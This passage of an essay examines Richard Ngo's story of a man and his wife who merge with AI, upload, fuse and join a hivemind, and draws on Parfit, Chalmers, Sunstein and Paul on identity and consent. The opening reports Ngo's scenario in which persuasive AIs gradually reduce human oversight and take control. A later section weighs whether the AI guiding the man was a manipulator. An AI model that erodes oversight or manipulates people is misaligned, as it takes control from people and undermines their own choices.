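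Ngo takes the danger seriously. When asked for a plausible doom scenario in the same interview, he described a country, perhaps the United States, whose factions hand more and more of the government to AIs to win their quarrels with each other. The AIs become persuasive enough to gradually reduce human oversight, and policy increasingly sidelines people in the economy. He said there may be "no discrete point" at which humanity loses control, and that the AIs that end up in control might be anything from very kind to sadistic.

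Ngo nevertheless avoids the phrase "gradual disempowerment". He predicted that people who dislike talking about an AI takeover would adopt it as a more comfortable substitute and use it to justify safety work that doesn't prepare for much more powerful systems. He would prefer a research field built around understanding or increasing human power. One of the paper's authors replied that this mostly didn't match their experience, and that the idea is inconvenient for AI companies too.

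In the interview, Ngo described a good future with several layers. Strange things happen far out in space, Earth stays closer to normal, and some communities live much as the Amish do now, so nobody has to change faster than they can bear. For this to work, the much more capable layers have to stay decent towards the people below them, and he said the way today's elites treat everyone else is probably an example of what not to do. The story has these layers, with billions of people still in their bodies while the hiveminds spread across the solar system, but it never shows what obligations the hiveminds have to those people or who could enforce them.

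## Do the man and Elena survive, and does their later approval count?

The man may never have joined a hivemind. On one reading, he and Elena had already died in the hospital, although Ngo writes that the man "barely feels the transition".

One LessWrong reader found the scene horrible. In this reader's view, the couple had moved so much of themselves into their technology that they were "powerless to do anything but die", and what carried on was at best a copy, which might be just like the man and Elena but was not the same two individuals. Another reader asked whether Ngo had made the scene horrifying on purpose. A defender of the story replied that nobody had died. The defender argued that if you extend your mind slowly with AI tools, the pattern that makes you who you are remains you, even as it moves into silicon. The defender also thought it mattered that the man gathers his copies'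 memories back into one mind.

A third critic brought up the ship of Theseus, a puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners replace its planks one at a time. Most people say it is, but the critic wrote that if someone takes a boat apart piece by piece and builds a house from the pieces, the result isn't a ship at all, "let alone the same ship". The critic thought the man was lost well before the hospital, when he stopped making decisions with his biological mind.

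The objection is stronger than it first looks because it doesn't depend on what the man is made of. A commenter with similar views said that a ship with all new planks had never changed, since its structure was the same. But the man's structure does change. He ends up with several streams of attention, downloaded skills and a brain that does very little of his mental work. However, a baby's mind also changes structure on the way to adulthood, and we don't regard growing up as death.

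### Replacing a brain slowly

The philosopher David Chalmers examined these questions in his 2010 article *The Singularity* and later published the relevant part separately as *Mind Uploading* (2014). He separates the question of whether an upload would be conscious from the question of whether it would be the same person.

For the first part, Chalmers imagines replacing a brain bit by bit with artificial parts, each of which does exactly what the old one did. The person behaves normally throughout. If their consciousness vanished suddenly, all of it would have depended on a single tiny component. If it faded, people could lose their colour vision, for example, and still sincerely insist that nothing had changed. Chalmers thinks it far more likely that consciousness stays. He admits that nobody knows why brains are conscious, and some philosophers hold that only living tissue can be, which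 would mean that nobody is conscious in the last third of Ngo's story.

A conscious upload could still be somebody else. If someone killed you, the survival of your perfect twin would be a limited comfort. Chalmers gives one argument on each side. In the argument against survival, a machine scans Dave without harming him and starts up a digital Dave. The original Dave still has his house and friends, and the digital one seems to be a copy. It is hard to see why destroying the original brain would make that copy Dave.

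On the other side, suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. It seems wrong to say that he dies in month 37, or in any other month. Anyone who says he does would have to accept, as the replacements get smaller, that swapping one neuron can kill a person. They could reply that Dave dies by degrees, but the matter in everyone's brain is also replaced gradually during life, so the same process might be killing all of us. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading. He is unsure about sudden uploading, but leans towards thinking they would survive that too.

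The defender's view of the story is close to this, but Ngo's hero doesn't go through Dave's procedure. Nobody replaces his neurons, and his brain stays whole until the hospital, while other machinery, some of it copied from that brain, is added around it. A briefer remark by Chalmers fits the story better. He thinks it would be reasonable to say he had survived if someone overhauled his mind one component at a time until it had a completely different design, provided each stage was psychologically continuous with the one before. So on his view, the man could probably survive the gradual shift of his thinking out of his brain, even if his mind ends up built very differently.

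It is less clear whether the man survives the death of his body. By then his brain may have been a small part of a single large mind, and he could survive its loss much as people survive losing some brain tissue. Or there may have been two minds in close contact, one biological and one digital, and the biological one died holding Elena's hand. Ngo's details favour a single mind, because memories were shared and thinking continued while the body slept. But those nights were only partial practice for losing the brain, which stayed active and connected during sleep.

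The fact that the man "barely feels" the change doesn't help show that he survives it. If the experience in his brain had stopped, the digital mind would have noticed just as little, and nobody else would have been left to report it.

### Parfit's way out

Derek Parfit, whose work lies behind most of this debate, thought we should care whether someone in the future will have the right psychological links to us, such as our memories, character and plans, rather than whether that person will be us. Parfit (1987), in *A Response*, compares a person to a club that stops meeting and starts again years later with the same name and rules. He thought that once we know who met and when, there is nothing further to find out about whether it is the same club or a new one exactly like it, and that the same is true of people.

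Parfit tests this on a man who meets his own replica and then learns that he is about to die. The replica tells him not to worry, because it will look after his children and finish his book. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argues that being destroyed and replicated is "about as good as ordinary survival". On this view, even if only copies left the hospital, as some readers say, the couple lost almost nothing. Parfit admitted that he found this hard to believe about himself. He also thought that ordinary survival is no better than being destroyed and replicated, because the deep extra fact we imagine it involves does not exist.

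Philosophers disagree about this. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, which Chalmers cites, 38% leaned towards saying that a person would survive a teletransporter that destroyed the body and rebuilt it from new matter, and 31% leaned towards saying the person would die. The survey had no question about uploading.

### Two people into one

It is harder to argue that the characters survive the second wedding than the hospital, because the wedding turns two people into one, whereas an upload can leave one person where there was one before. If ze is both the man and Elena, then the man is Elena, which is false. Ze might be only one of them, but nothing in the story favours either. Anyone who thinks survival requires being strictly the same person should therefore conclude that neither the man nor Elena survived the wedding.

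Merging gradually doesn't fix this. The couple combine bit by bit during the ceremony, so we could run the hundred-month argument for each of them, with each small step leaving the same person in place. Both arguments would end at ze, and they can't both be right. Either some small step ends a person, or the argument only works for steps that don't mix people together. Someone who uses the argument to defend the upload can accept that restriction, but then can't also use it to defend the merger.

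Parfit considered almost exactly this case in his 1971 paper *Personal Identity*. He imagines two people whose bodies grow together while they are unconscious. One person wakes up and can remember both lives, "but some things must be lost". Compatible wishes can both remain, so if one of the pair wants to visit Venice and the other Padua, the resulting person will want to visit both. Opposed wishes cancel out. If one hates red hair and always votes Labour, and the other loves red hair and always votes Conservative, the resulting person is indifferent to red hair and is a floating voter.

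Parfit doubted that this was death. Many people would welcome a treatment that changed some of their traits, and two people could choose each other for fusion as carefully as they would for marriage, perhaps after a "trial fusion". He concluded that fusion was neither clearly survival nor clearly a failure to survive, so survival must come in degrees. In 1987, though, he agreed with a critic that the example "raises many doubts" and said this was why he had discussed it only very briefly in his book.

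Ngo's couple follow this advice closely, since their minds have been growing together for years. But Ngo never names anything that cancels out. Elena's fear that her husband would leave her presumably disappears, since there is no longer anyone who could leave. His pleasure in watching her across a room must disappear for the same reason, so their main loss may be each other.

Joining the hivemind is a smaller step, since its members remain distinct and ze enters it gradually. Parfit imagined beings who fuse every autumn and divide every spring. The word "I" would cover only half a year of such a life, so they would talk about more or less closely related past and future selves. This way of talking would suit the hivemind quite well. On Chalmers's approach, too, gradual entry should be safe as long as each member's stream of thought continues.

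One of Ngo's readers thought the danger would come after people joined the hivemind. The reader predicted that ideas inside it would compete for computing power, and that a destructive idea could tear it apart in milliseconds, much as a virus bursts a cell. When someone asked whether a very intelligent brain would have the same problem, the reader listed brilliant people who had suffered mental breakdowns. This is speculation, but the reader is right that a person could survive joining and still not last.

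### The man who comes back

When the hivemind splits in the final scene, "he" returns, although the member who joined was "ze". The split goes further than it needed to by also undoing the second wedding.

This seems to show that he was there all along. Parfit describes a student who can disconnect the two halves of his brain at will. Near the end of a maths exam he separates them, tries a different method with each, then rejoins them and writes up the better answer. We would call that one person whose mind was briefly divided. Perhaps the man and Elena were the reverse case, two people whose minds were temporarily joined, though the joining lasted decades.

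But the scene would read the same way if the hivemind had stored the man's memories and built a new man out of them, because the new man would also marvel at how lonely it was to be back in his own head. Chalmers calls this reconstructive uploading, and he asks whether an Einstein rebuilt from records would be Einstein or only a very good copy. Ngo treats the man in the scene as the original by writing "he". An author is entitled to make that choice, but it gives readers who doubted that the man survived the merger no new reason to change their minds.

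Parfit suggested that after a great enough change we might say "It was not I who did that, but an earlier self", and he let the speaker decide when a change is great enough. The man's last thought fits this view better than the view that he simply survives. He says "I love you" to his younger self as one would to another person, and the story has just described ze as "a very different person now".

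### Does it help that he is grateful?

If the man did survive, there is a simple argument that the changes were good for him. He has lived both lives, so nobody else is in a better position to judge them, and he endorses the second. He also feels only love for the man he was at the start.

The man's gratitude is hard to rely on because the assistant told him at the start that he would feel this way, and AI systems then spent years helping to shape his mind. A wise guide and a skilled manipulator would both have left him grateful. If each would do so nineteen times out of twenty, we can't use his gratitude to tell which one he had. It does count against a clumsy guide, who would have left him with regrets, but people are more worried about a skilled manipulator.

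Nudges raise a mild version of this problem. A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented that steers people without forbidding anything, and defenders of nudges often say that one is good if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2017) points out in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* that this test works well when people already know what they want and the nudge helps them get it, but less well when the nudge produces the preferences by which they later approve of it. People might then have been content with either of two nudges, so asking them afterwards can't show which is better.

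The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that some choices are like this even when nobody is steering. *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman, 2015) quotes her definitions. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you couldn't have learned without having it. It is personally transformative if it changes your point of view enough to revise your "core preferences", or how you experience being yourself. Having a child can do both, and merging with your wife surely would. You could ask people who have already done it, but according to the page for Paul's interview on the Mindscape podcast, you can't learn from their answers whether the choice is good from your current point of view.

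Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that for choices like these the test has no unique answer, because people might be happy whichever way they choose. Ngo doesn't say whether the billions who stayed out of the hiveminds are also glad, but if they are, the man's gladness doesn't show that he chose better than they did.

Another worry is that people may stop wanting things because they can't have them. In La Fontaine's fable, a hungry fox can't reach some ripe grapes, so he decides they are too green. *Sour Grapes* (Elster 2016, first published in 1983) calls such wants adaptive preferences. By his own account, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him. But he thinks they are too green only because he can't have them, so it would be odd to justify keeping them from him by pointing to his preferences.

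The man most resembles the fox before he changes. He likes his glasses because they feel secluded, and he assumes that most comfortable people are just killing time. Later he sees that friendship "was there for the taking this whole time". If his early wants had adapted to loneliness, we shouldn't treat his younger self's judgment as final either. But ze also looks a little like the fox while outside the hivemind. Ze gives up on being exceptional once zir children have outgrown zir, and decides that the real wish was to belong, which is what the hivemind offers. Ze may have discovered a wish ze had all along, or ze may have adjusted zir wishes to what was available.

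### What he wanted beforehand

The best reply on the man's behalf relies on what he wanted at the beginning, not on his later approval. He starts out lonely, ashamed of himself and wanting acknowledgement. His throat clenches when the assistant says that he will one day love the person he is now. He wants friends, less shame and somewhere to belong, and he gets them. This is Sunstein's easy case, in which help serves wishes that a person already had. Wishes that he had before the assistant arrived are harder to attribute to manipulation.

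The reply applies to the book club, the work on his shame and the courtship of Elena. It partly applies to the implant, since his concern for his copies was his own, however much coaching he had received by then. It hardly applies to the hospital, because the lonely programmer never wanted a faster mind for its own sake.

The merger fits the young man's wishes least. He wanted someone to be with, and once he has merged with his wife he no longer has her to be with. The hivemind fits better, if belonging really was what he had wanted all along, because it gives him company again. The voyage to the stars fits better still, since he had dreamed about it as a teenager. So the fit is weakest in the middle, from the hospital to the second wedding, and those are also the steps he is least certain to have survived. If he died at the hospital or the second wedding, he had already got most of what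 he wanted, and someone else feels the gratitude at the end.

The defender on LessWrong also argued that even if the couple foolishly died, the beings at the end of the story could have been far worse, since they value many of the things the defender values and seem good at making decisions together. The defender thought it more likely that in reality everyone would die and leave behind nothing like a human copy, perhaps only an AI with no feelings or interest in other people, which would fill the universe with something pointless.

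This is a fairly strong argument about what should inherit the future. It doesn't by itself show that the man and Elena survive, since people who leave kind and capable children behind have still died. For someone who agrees with Parfit, though, the two questions are hard to separate, because a successor with your memories, your loves and your old dream of space has much of what survival consists of. The reader who had called the hospital scene horrible accepted part of the argument, writing that this future was less bad than everyone dying, assuming there were still living people with some power over their lives. But the reader thought it was no less tragic for the man and Elena, who had killed themselves and never realized what was happening.
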